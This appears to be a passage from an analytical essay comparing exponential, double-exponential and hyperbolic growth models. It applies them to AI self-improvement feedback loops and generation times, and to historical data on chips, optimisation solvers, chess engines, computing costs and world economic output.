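W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

Effective compute is a product with spending as one factor, so exponential growth in spending adds a constant amount to its growth rate. In Kurzweil's model, spending multiplies the growth rate of knowledge, so exponential growth in spending makes knowledge grow double-exponentially. If spending stopped rising, knowledge would keep growing exponentially at the rate it had reached.

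It is a very strong assumption that the growth rate of knowledge rises in proportion to spending. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI chips, the growth rate of knowledge also rises 2.5-fold a year. Computing power per dollar that doubled once a year at the start would double every 23 days after three years. Yet they estimate that chips improve by a steady factor of 1.5 a year. The model leaves out the possibility that improvements become harder to find, which could cancel much or all of the effect of rising spending.

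An earlier version of the derivation contains a mistake. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), began with the same assumptions but printed this solution:

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

Kurzweil called this a double exponential, but raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the formula simplifies to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). The exponent grows only as time squared, so the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. The book's formula is correct, and so is the description of a separate curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computing data. That curve is a double exponential, but a slow one, since its growth rate doubles about every 57 years.

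In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil writes that more resources go into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, but in his equations spending rises on a fixed schedule, regardless of how computing improves. If spending were instead proportional to some power of W, even a small one, dW/dt would be proportional to W raised to a power above 1. Kurzweil shows in the same appendix that such equations lead to a singularity.

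Kurzweil rejects a singularity of this kind because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. That is a good reason to expect any such equation to fail eventually, but we can't use it to determine which equation describes growth before then.

### Which equations reach infinity

Most of these models have the form dA/dt = f(A), where A is the quantity that feeds back on its own growth. The growth rate is f(A)/A, so the shape of the curve depends on how this ratio changes as A increases. The table shows three cases, where k is a positive constant and A starts above 1.

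| f(A) | Growth rate | Effect of each doubling of A on the growth rate | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| kA | k | None | Exponential |
| kA ln A | k ln A | Adds a fixed amount | Double-exponential |
| kA^p, with p above 1 | kA^(p−1) | Multiplies it by 2^(p−1) | Hyperbolic |

To find out whether A reaches infinity on a finite date, add up the time that each small increase takes. When A is growing at f(A) per year, an increase of dA takes dA/f(A) years. The time from the starting value A₀ to infinity is therefore

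T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite and f(A) is positive for all A from A₀ upward, there is a singularity after T years. With k set to 1, the integral for f(A) = A is ln A, which rises without limit. For A ln A it is ln(ln A), which also rises without limit, but extremely slowly. For A^p with p greater than 1, it is A₀^(1−p)/(p−1), which is finite.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) found that bringing p closer to 1 postpones the singularity but never removes it. If growth begins at one doubling a year, the quantity reaches infinity in 1.4 years for p = 2, 14 years for p = 1.1 and 144 years for p = 1.01. In the last case, the singularity makes almost no practical difference in the first ten years, when the quantity grows about 1,300-fold and an exponential would grow about 1,000-fold.

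Only a narrow range of functions lies between A and A^p. Moravec found that an equation much like A ln A gives a double exponential, and that squaring the logarithmic factor restores the singularity. Multiplying A ln A by ln(ln A) gives a triple exponential, which is still finite at every date. Ord calls all growth that reaches infinity on a finite date "singular", because not all of it is hyperbolic.

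Ord suggests that the equation for a double exponential may be less implausibly exact than it seems, because its two factors, A and ln A, could come from different sources. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results, individual output might rise with ln A and total output with A ln A. Kurzweil used a similar argument about the value of a network to its users. But duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of this range, and Ord would consider the possibility of little importance if feedback were instantaneous.

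The choice of units can also affect whether growth counts as superexponential. Chess ratings rise with the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially when measured by those odds. Singularities depend less on the units. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, but a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, can't reach infinity.

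### The time a feedback loop takes

These equations assume that every improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, researchers have to design a new AI system, train it and put it to work before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that whether a singularity is possible depends on it.

If Aₙ is the level after n loops, each loop adds f(Aₙ):

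Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. With instantaneous feedback, A reaches infinity after one year. If each loop takes a year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after six years, about 11 trillion. This growth is roughly double-exponential, because A approximately squares each year, but A is finite at every date.

If every loop takes at least some minimum time, growth can't be singular, whatever f(A) is, because only a finite number of loops fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be superexponential, because each loop may multiply A by more than the previous one did.

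A singularity requires infinitely many loops within a finite period, so the loop times must shrink quickly enough to have a finite total. The total is finite if each loop takes half as long as the last, but not if the nth loop takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on). The gains per loop matter much less, and can even shrink, as long as their sum grows without limit.

Ord gives two examples of how sharp this condition is. In one, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, it takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity, but that doesn't make it faster over any period people care about. If A starts at 1 in both, the first passes 10^600 in a little over two years. The second reaches only about 70 after fifty years, and its singularity comes after about a hundred.

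The more important effect of generation time on takeoff speed is that it can limit the growth rate. Suppose that every loop doubles AI capability, the first takes 12 months, and each takes 30% less time than the last. The loop times add up to 40 months, so capability becomes infinite at that point (a singularity). Now suppose that no loop can take less than one month. The first seven loops are unaffected. They take almost 37 months and raise capability 128-fold, and the limit can't be seen in the data from this period. After that, capability doubles once a month, so at 40 months it is about 1,000 times its starting level instead of infinite.

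Ord thinks AI progress could well follow this pattern. As AI takes over more of the research, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times stop falling, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and later levels off as AI approaches some upper limit. The return to exponential growth depends on each loop multiplying capability by about the same factor. If the factor kept rising, growth would keep accelerating even with a fixed generation time.

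Nobody has measured the minimum generation time, and it would differ by kind of improvement. Ord estimates that it takes seconds to improve the software around an AI model, months to improve the first and largest stage of its training, and decades to replace the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The quickest loops probably can't support an explosion alone, because each improves only a small part of the system and would stop producing gains if the rest stayed the same.

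A limit on generation time would not necessarily make AI progress manageable. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

### Telling the curves apart in short data series

The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow at close to one doubling a year. The first grows at a constant rate. The second's growth rate doubles every two years. The third takes a year to double, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, which corresponds to p ≈ 1.4.

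| Years from the start | Constant growth rate | Growth rate doubles every two years | Each doubling takes 76% as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 39 | 25 |
| 3.5 | 11 | 113 | 102 |
| 4 | 16 | 400 | 3,400 |

The hyperbolic quantity reaches infinity after about 4.2 years, but it is behind the double-exponential one for the first three and a half years. After two years it is only 30% above the exponential, a gap that could easily be measurement error for something as hard to measure as AI capability. After three years it is three times as high as the exponential, which would be hard to miss, but by then it is only 14 months from reaching infinity.

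A forecaster who has noticed the acceleration still has to choose among accelerating curves. Suppose the true curve is the hyperbola in the table, and the forecaster has exact measurements from the start, after one year and after two. A curve whose growth rate rises linearly can match all three measurements, and so can a double exponential. For the third year, the first curve predicts 18 and the second predicts 20, so another year of data would barely separate them, although the true value is 25. For the fourth year, they predict 79 and about 120, while the true value is 3,400.

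Comparing the growth rates of two consecutive years gives a forecaster even less information. The estimate that the pace at Anthropic doubled is such a comparison. A quantity that doubles once in the first year and twice in the second will double twice in the third if the pace stays at its second-year level, three times if the yearly number of doublings keeps rising by one, and four times if that number keeps doubling. A hyperbola through the same points reaches infinity about seven months into the third year.

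More precise data would help to choose among these curves over the range already observed, but could never confirm or rule out a singularity. Whether there is one depends on how f(A) or the generation time behaves all the way to infinity, and slow growth over one range can give way to faster growth later. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the logarithm of the measure grows only as time squared, as in Kurzweil's faulty formula. Someone who had considered only equations of the form A^p would mistake this for hyperbolic growth, because all superexponential growth in that family is hyperbolic.

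Ord would still count rising growth rates as some evidence for an explosion, but would also look at how fast generation times are falling and how much further they could fall. An outside observer can't work out generation times from a capability curve, because a one-month loop that doubles capability gives the same doubling time as a two-month loop that quadruples it. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

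## Technologies improved in several ways at once

Researchers have split decades of progress in a few technologies into factors and estimated the size of each. Their results let us check the arithmetic of combined trends against real data, including what happens to the total when one factor stops improving. Growth rates add when factors multiply, so the easiest way to compare factors is to count the doublings each one contributed.

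### Components on a chip

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, correctly predicted that the number of components on the most complex chips would double every year for ten years. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth since 1959 into three factors.

Sixteen yearly doublings, starting from a single transistor, give about 65,000 components. Moore estimated from data on real chips that the largest chips had grown 20-fold in area, and that finer lines had let engineers fit 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which largely meant putting components where earlier chips had insulation and wiring.

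| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16 |

Cleverness is whatever the other two factors don't explain, so its size depends on how Moore measured them. Moore left the 1959 transistor out of his measure of finer lines because nobody had tried to make its features small. Its lines and the gaps between them averaged about 100 micrometres, compared with about 5 in 1975. Including it would raise the factor for finer lines to roughly 400 and cut the factor for cleverness to about 8.

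The factors also shared causes. Larger chips and finer lines both required money and silicon with fewer defects. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that a piece of production equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years of the paper's publication. Chip companies could pay because their revenue was also growing exponentially, but Moore pointed out that this growth could not last. If the trend had continued, chips would have made up 10% of world output by about 2025.

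The most complex chip in 1975 was a type of memory called a charge-coupled device, which packs its components side by side with almost no wasted space. In the 1975 paper, Moore concluded that cleverness could add at most another factor of four, while the other two sources of growth could continue for years. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by 1980.

Moore had expected the slowdown to take five years to arrive, because Intel had larger charge-coupled memories almost ready for sale, but it came immediately. Particles from the packaging turned out to erase stored bits, and the new memories never reached the market. The other two factors behaved as Moore had predicted. Lines kept getting finer at almost exactly the old rate, and chip area grew only slightly more slowly than before. Without cleverness, the table gives 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or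 one every 21 months. In 1995 Moore found that this combined trend matched the later data better than the two-year doubling he had announced.

### The end of rising clock speeds

For decades, smaller transistors also made chips faster. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors while keeping the heat from each square millimetre constant. Designers could then raise the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, without overheating the chip. Clock speeds in personal computers rose from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years.

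But at very small sizes, transistors leak current, and chips began to run hotter than Dennard's method predicted. Clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz in the first half of the 2000s. The number of components kept growing, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

A faster clock speeds up old software automatically, but extra cores help only with work that a program can divide among them. According to *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022), existing programs get almost no benefit from extra cores until programmers substantially redesign them. After chipmakers switched from faster clocks to more cores, the value of a better chip depended much more on the software running on it.

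### Linear programming

Linear programming, the method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, offers the best-known comparison of hardware and software. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports results for CPLEX, a commercial program that solves such problems. Between 1988 and 2004, better algorithms made it about 3,300 times faster and better machines made it another 1,600 times faster. The product is 5,280,000, so a calculation that would have taken two months in 1988 took about a second in 2004. (Bixby's table describes the total as 3,300 times 2,000, but the printed result matches 1,600.)

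Bixby measured the algorithms by running three of them on every test problem and counting only the fastest on each. He acknowledges that this choice is disputable. Part of the gain comes from having more good algorithms to choose from, and a user would have to run all three or guess which would be fastest to get the full benefit.

*Algorithms vs Moore's Law* (Cook, 2015) quotes a larger, often-repeated figure from a US federal report, which credits algorithms with a 43,000-fold speedup and processors with a speedup of about 1,000-fold. The figure for algorithms appears to rest on one production-planning problem. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports that such a problem took 29.8 days with the 1988 software and 59.1 seconds with the 2003 version on the same computer, a 43,500-fold gain. This is 13 times the gain that Bixby found across a full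 set of test problems.

Better hardware affected the development of algorithms here. Bixby recalls that the more capable computers of the 1970s let programmers try ideas that would have been unworkable on older machines. Better hardware can also make old algorithmic work unnecessary. Cook notes that programmers once put great effort into moving small pieces of data between disk and memory, but even huge problems now fit almost entirely in memory.

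Improvement in both factors later slowed. Bixby found essentially no improvement in the standard linear programming algorithms after 2004. Koch and colleagues compared the best programs from around 2001 with the best from 2020, and their figures imply much longer doubling times.

| | Bixby, 1988–2004 | Doubling time | Koch and colleagues, about 2001–2020 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3,300 | 16 months | 9 | 6 years |
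| Machines | 1,600 | 18 months | 20 | 4.4 years |
| Combined | 5,280,000 | 9 months | 180 | 2.5 years |

The two studies used different test problems, so the comparison is rough. The figure for machines also leaves out most of the progress in chips after clock speeds stalled, because Koch and colleagues tested the machines with programs that mostly used one core. When they kept the other cores busy, the gain in one test fell by half, since the cores share memory.

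Naik used linear programming to illustrate how engineers can produce exponential growth by improving many factors in turn. The slowdown suggests that the easy improvements ran out. The combined gain may also differ from the product of the separate gains. Koch and colleagues explain that one simplifying step often helps the next simplify the problem further, so two features together can achieve more than their separate gains would suggest. In other cases, when programmers switch a feature off, the remaining ones make up for part of the loss.

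### Why speed-up figures disagree

Measurements differ even more for mixed-integer programming, a related method for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to build. Bixby tested twelve versions of CPLEX, dating from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 problems. Comparing each version with the next and multiplying the gains gave a speed-up of more than 29,000 times. Koch and colleagues cite Lodi, who compared the oldest and newest of these versions directly on a similar number of problems and found a speed-up of 68 times.

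The time limit probably explains most of the difference. Both tests stopped a program after 30,000 seconds, and in Lodi's test the oldest version left 85% of the problems unsolved. If a problem that would have taken that version a century counts as 30,000 seconds, the measured speed-up is far too small. Comparing neighbouring versions reduces this error, because their speeds are closer together. But Bixby left out problems that neither version in a pair could solve, so each comparison used a different set of problems, and the product of the gains is not the speed-up on any single set.

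Koch and colleagues found that better mixed-integer algorithms gave a speed-up of about 50 times between 2001 and 2020, but this figure excludes problems that the old programs could not solve. In one standard collection, those programs failed to solve 149 problems within 24 hours. The researchers warn that including more such problems and extending the time limit can produce any speed-up.

### Linear programming on graphics processors

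Graphics processors have since become a new source of progress in linear programming. Lu and Yang argue in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) that ordinary processors shaped all the classical algorithms. In the simplex algorithm, for example, each step depends on the last, so it is poorly suited to graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading programs used graphics processors as late as 2020.

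Newer programs use a different family of algorithms, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Lu and Yang timed the main operations on 383 test problems. The advantage of a graphics processor in this multiplication grew in proportion to the size of the problem. The benefit was smaller and less regular for one operation that older methods depend on, and almost zero for another. Hardware and algorithms are each worth much less without the other, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the resulting progress comes from each.

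### Computer chess and the Elo scale

Elo rating is the standard measure of playing strength in chess. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) reports that the best chess programs rose from about 1,500 Elo points in the mid-1960s to 3,200 in 2011, in nearly a straight line. Computing power grew exponentially over the same period. Whether this exponential growth produced only linear progress in chess depends on what an Elo point means.

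The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will share the points when they play each other:

stronger player's points / weaker player's points = 10^(difference / 400)

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a scoring ratio of 1.8 to 1, or 64% of the game points. A lead of 400 gives 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives 100 to 1. Elo is therefore a logarithm of playing strength, as measured by this ratio.

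*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) analyzes chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Their ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, so a typical program's odds of beating a fixed opponent doubled about every 3.2 years. The computing power the programs used grew by 38% a year, and each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 points, which multiplies the odds by about four.

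Thompson and colleagues emphasise that linear gains required exponentially more computing, whereas economists usually assume that output rises with some power of an input. Both descriptions fit the same chess data, in which ratings rise with the logarithm of computing and the odds of winning rise with computing to the power of 0.6.

The way chess programs search helps explain the straight line. A program examines possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on, so each further move multiplies the number of positions. By one estimate, a program must run six times as fast to look one move further ahead. In experiments with Belle, an early chess machine, each extra move added about 200 rating points. Exponential growth in speed therefore adds moves, and rating points, at a constant rate.

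This explanation seems to leave too little room for better software. At 38% a year, computing power grows sixfold in 5.6 years, and 200 points every 5.6 years is 36 points a year, which would account for almost all of the improvement. But Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level a few years later with far more computing power.

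Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found a likely reason for the discrepancy. In the Belle experiments, searching an extra move ahead added 200 points only up to a rating of about 2,000, and less above that. Faster computers would therefore have contributed less as programs became stronger, and better software would have made up the difference.

### Hardware's share of progress in chess

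Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. Software improved over the same decades, and their method credits computing power with any software gains that happened alongside it, so computing power did not necessarily cause 88% of the progress.

Grace instead attributes about half of an average gain of 50 points a year to hardware. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace used published work to estimate how much a doubling of hardware adds to a rating, and attributed the rest of the gain to software. Moore likewise treated the contribution of cleverness as a residual.

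Estimates of hardware's contribution vary widely. In 2008 a Swedish chess rating organisation moved its tests to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by an average of 120 points. After subtracting the likely effects of the other two changes, Grace estimated that doubling the speed added 0 to 30 points, while people on chess forums usually estimate 60. If speed doubles every 18 months, Grace's estimate comes to 0 to 20 points a year and the forum estimate to 40. Hardware could therefore account for anywhere from none to 80% of the total improvement.

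Converting ratings back into computing power introduces the same uncertainty. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) studies Stockfish, a leading chess program, and treats every 99 rating points as a doubling of software efficiency. A 200-point improvement then counts as a fourfold gain, but it would count as a tenfold gain at 60 points per doubling.

Some software progress also consists of learning to use larger computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two experiments to separate this from other progress. One would measure how much better new programs are at the task the old ones were designed for. The other would also include the benefit of adapting to newer hardware. Most existing measurements fall between the two, so their results depend on which computer the tester used.

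Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power also went with linear improvement in Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In weather forecasting, ten times as much computing improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. For the oil company BP, ten times as much computing raised the share of successful wells by 43 percentage points, but the share also fell by 14 points each year as the easier wells ran out. By these figures, BP had to double its computing power every year to keep its success rate constant.

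### Six kinds of algorithm

Grace's study covered five other kinds of problem besides chess and Go, which together make up one of its six domains.

| Domain | Progress that Grace found | Contribution of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | About 50 Elo points a year in chess; one handicap stone a year in Go | About half |
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15% a year in competitions | Nearly all, as the hardware changed little |
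| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear; computing time also grew about 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Planning and scheduling | Some mixed-integer programs doubled in speed every year | All, because the tests used fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Accuracy rose more and more slowly | Not separated |

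Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware in many of these areas. If hardware doubled in speed every 18 months, the two together would double performance every 9 to 12 months.

Grace considered this estimate optimistic, because people tend to study and report on problems where progress is fast. The logic puzzles show how large this bias can be. In competitions from 2007 to 2011, the time needed to solve practical and handmade puzzles fell by about 19% a year, a rate that would make solving them about four times faster after seven years. Grace also looked at a list an expert had compiled afterwards to illustrate progress. One puzzle on it took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 180,000-fold improvement, although some of that may have come from faster computers. Even this list included a puzzle that no program had solved within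 the time limit.

Similarly, a report arguing for large-scale computer simulation credited algorithms with a ten-million-fold improvement in simulations of magnetic materials between 1970 and 1995, and hardware with only a thousandfold improvement. Grace therefore trusts competitions, which choose their problems in advance, more than examples that people pick afterwards.

Grace also points out that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. For example, a gain of one percentage point in translation accuracy may be more useful at 90% than at 30%. To predict whether self-improvement would accelerate, Grace suggests measuring outputs in the same way as inputs.

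### When factors run out

Moore could see that gains from cleverness were running out because a chip has only so much space to fill. This is harder to recognise when there is no physical limit. By the 1980s, after nearly forty years of work, many experts thought that the simplex algorithm had little room left for improvement. Then in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a competing method, which revived research on both methods, and most of Bixby's 3,300-fold gain came afterwards.

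Something similar happened in machine learning. In 2012 the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that software for vision and language tended to reach a plateau well below human ability. Later that year, AlexNet had an error rate of about 15% in an image-recognition contest, compared with about 25% for its competitors. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the kind of network it used, told a colleague of Grace's that the method was already well established. The new part was a very efficient version for graphics processors, which let the researchers train the network in about a week and try many variations.

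Some new factors can provide only a single boost. The largest improvement in Bixby's mixed-integer tests, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when programmers implemented a backlog of some thirty years of published theory in CPLEX.

New factors don't always arrive in time to keep a trend going. Nothing replaced cleverness, so the growth in components slowed to the rate that the other two factors could sustain. Extra cores replaced rising clock speeds for some programs but did little for others. Linear programming went through years of slow progress before graphics processors became useful. In these cases, new factors restarted growth or kept it going, but the combined growth rate did not keep rising for decades.

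Even this record probably makes replacement look more reliable than it is. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) argues that the law seems accurate partly because people kept changing its doubling time and the kind of chip that counted. When memory chips became the most densely packed product, people plotted those and dropped microprocessors, which would have fallen below the line. Researchers also rarely collect decades of data on a technology that stalled early, so the cases available for study are mostly those in which a new source of progress appeared.

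## Long-run records of technology and economic growth

The histories of chips, solvers and chess programs cover only a few decades each. Records spanning a century or more cover several generations of a technology's machinery, so they can show whether the combined growth rate stayed constant, kept rising or jumped when something new arrived.

### Six information technologies since the nineteenth century

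*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tests whether information technology has improved at a constant rate. It uses six series that Koh and Magee had compiled. Three measure how much information fits into a given volume, how much a cable carries per second, and how many calculations a machine does per second. The other three measure the same abilities relative to cost. Five of the six series reach back to the nineteenth century, and each spans very different technologies. The storage data, for example, run from punch cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks.

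The researchers kept only record holders, meaning observations that no earlier one had surpassed. This suits patchy historical data because it requires knowing only the best technology of each period.

Koh and Magee had fitted an exponential to each series. Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve, in which y is performance and t is the date:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

The parameter λ sets the shape of the curve, which becomes an exponential as λ approaches 0. For other values, the growth rate is β × y^(−λ), so the curve follows the feedback equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 − λ. A negative λ makes p greater than 1, so growth is hyperbolic and the doubling time falls by 0.69 × |λ| years every year. If λ were −0.1, a doubling time of five years would shrink by 25 days a year and reach zero after 72 years.

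The model also allows errors in neighbouring years to be correlated. A technology that is ahead of its trend one year is usually still ahead the next, and without this allowance a run of good years could look like a bend in the trend.

In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant, so the researchers rejected a constant growth rate for each. Each fitted curve has a singularity, but they found its date far too uncertain to be meaningful.

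They then tried two other accelerating curves, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a date estimated from the data. They compared the curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-piece curve beat the hyperbola on five of the six series, and the hyperbola beat the double exponential on four. All the differences were too small to settle which curve is best. The curves nearly coincide over the period with data but diverge widely afterwards.

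Nagy and colleagues did not treat the breaks in the two-piece curves as real technological revolutions. They also expected those curves to forecast badly, because a trend that has changed once may change again.

The upward bends can occur even if no single technology accelerates. A series of record holders follows whichever technology is best at the time, so its growth rate rises whenever a faster-improving technology takes the lead, as in a sum of exponentials.

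### A wartime break or a smooth acceleration

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found a much more abrupt change in the cost of calculation. The study covers 253 devices, from manual arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. Its measure of performance changes from the speed of addition on early calculators to suites of demanding programs on modern machines. To check whether linking these different measures had distorted the series, Nordhaus tested a modern computer on ordinary additions and multiplications. It was about 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion that the linked measures implied.

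The table converts Nordhaus's estimated growth rates into the time it took for the cost of a calculation to halve, after adjusting for inflation.

| Period | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No clear decline |
| 1945–1955 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 38 months |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months |

Nordhaus's best estimate for the break is 1944, although nearby years fit almost as well. Before then, machines had made surprisingly little difference. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four of five events.

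The evidence from before the war is thin. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of the early machines' speed can differ threefold. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the study, estimated the improvement over the century before the war at perhaps tenfold, or one doubling every 30 years, which is still very slow by post-war standards.

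Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to computing data, with a growth rate that rises smoothly by about 13% a decade. In Nordhaus's data, the growth rate instead jumped from almost nothing in the mid-1940s, fell by half over the next few decades and then more than tripled. A smooth curve can follow the long-run trend in such data, but it is unreliable for estimating growth in any particular decade.

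The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi objected to this kind of smoothing in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. Tuomi argued that people had stretched a claim about the cheapest way to make chips into claims about processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. Kurzweil's curve extends the trend back to 1900, long before chips existed. Tuomi writes in the paper's conclusion, reproduced in the mailing-list post *An Abstract from Moore's Law by LIkka Tuomi*, that such extensions removed some of the "kinks in historical evolution".

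Defenders of Kurzweil answer that every technology slows as it matures, so the acceleration appears only across a succession of technologies. The two sides could therefore agree about every kink and still disagree about whether the next technology will arrive in time. An analyst looking for kinks can also make the same data support many different stories by choosing where each segment begins. To avoid this, Nagy and colleagues estimated the break's location from the data, but they still could not show that a break described history better than a smooth curve.

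### Computing costs since 2000

Kurzweil fitted the curve to twentieth-century data, so prices since 2000 are an independent test of it. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using standard performance tests and the prices of individual chips. The table converts the paper's results into halving times.

| Period | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors |
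|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 19 months | Not measured |
| 2005–2015 | 40 months | 25 months (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 44 months |

The 21-year halving time for ordinary processors probably exaggerates the slowdown. It averages four measures of performance, and on one of them the cost of calculation rose after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI may have pushed up the price of chips that do well on this measure, and that shortages during the pandemic may have added to the increase. Without that measure, the halving time is a little under eight years.

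Graphics processors took over a growing share of the world's computing during this period, so the overall trend depends on how much weight they get. Coyle and Hampton tried three sets of weights, which gave combined halving times after 2015 ranging from 3.6 to 16 years. With every set, costs fell more slowly in 2005–2015 than in 2000–2005, and more slowly still after 2015, whereas a double exponential requires the decline to speed up.

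The blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) nevertheless argues that Kurzweil's curve has held up. Its author added one new point, a $270 AMD graphics card, which fell close to the curve. Fitting by eye, the author estimated that the computing power a dollar buys now doubles every 0.93 years. The post projects a gain of very roughly 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about 10-fold under exponential growth.

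Little of that difference comes from acceleration. If the doubling time stayed at 0.93 years, the gain over seven years would be about 185-fold. If the growth rate instead kept rising at Kurzweil's pace, the gain would be about 230-fold. The forecast depends much more on whether the current doubling time is 11 months or about 25 months, as tenfold growth implies.

A single point near the curve can't settle this, because progress could have run ahead of the curve for a while and then slowed. One commenter, a former chip designer, gave figures that fit this pattern. The computing power a dollar could buy rose 100-fold in the six years to 2003, but the next 100-fold gain took nine years and the one after that took eleven. The doubling time therefore rose from 11 months to 16 and then 20. These figures use the best value available at each date, which is closer to Kurzweil's method than an average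 over all chips.

A chip's measured speed also depends on which operations are counted. The post lists one Nvidia graphics card at about 83 trillion operations a second. A commenter instead counted operations that the card's specialised circuits perform on less precise numbers, and got a figure eight times as high. Switching from the first measure to the second partway through a series would make speed appear to double three extra times.

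### World output as a succession of growth modes

The record for the world economy is far longer and much rougher. One reading is that growth has been hyperbolic. *Does economic history point toward a singularity* discusses the hypothesis that, until the twentieth century, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the level of output. This corresponds to p = 2 in the feedback equation.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) interprets the record differently, as long periods of exponential growth with occasional switches to a much faster rate. In the May 2000 version, Hanson fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. One adds exponentials together. The other combines them with the constant-elasticity formula, which has an extra parameter for how sharply each transition happens.

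| Growth mode | Doubling time in the sum | Doubling time in the constant-elasticity model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | Not needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both models had an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Hanson found it hard to say what the 58-year mode in the sum might represent. It seems to be there only because the industrial transition was more gradual than a sum of two exponentials allows. The constant-elasticity model fits this gradual transition by treating farming and industry as complements, so the growth rate rises gradually over centuries.

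Hanson suggests that the faster modes didn't start earlier because each may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. A new mode can also exist for a long time before it affects total output. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Hanson tentatively suggests that science-like ways of creating and spreading knowledge set the industrial mode apart.

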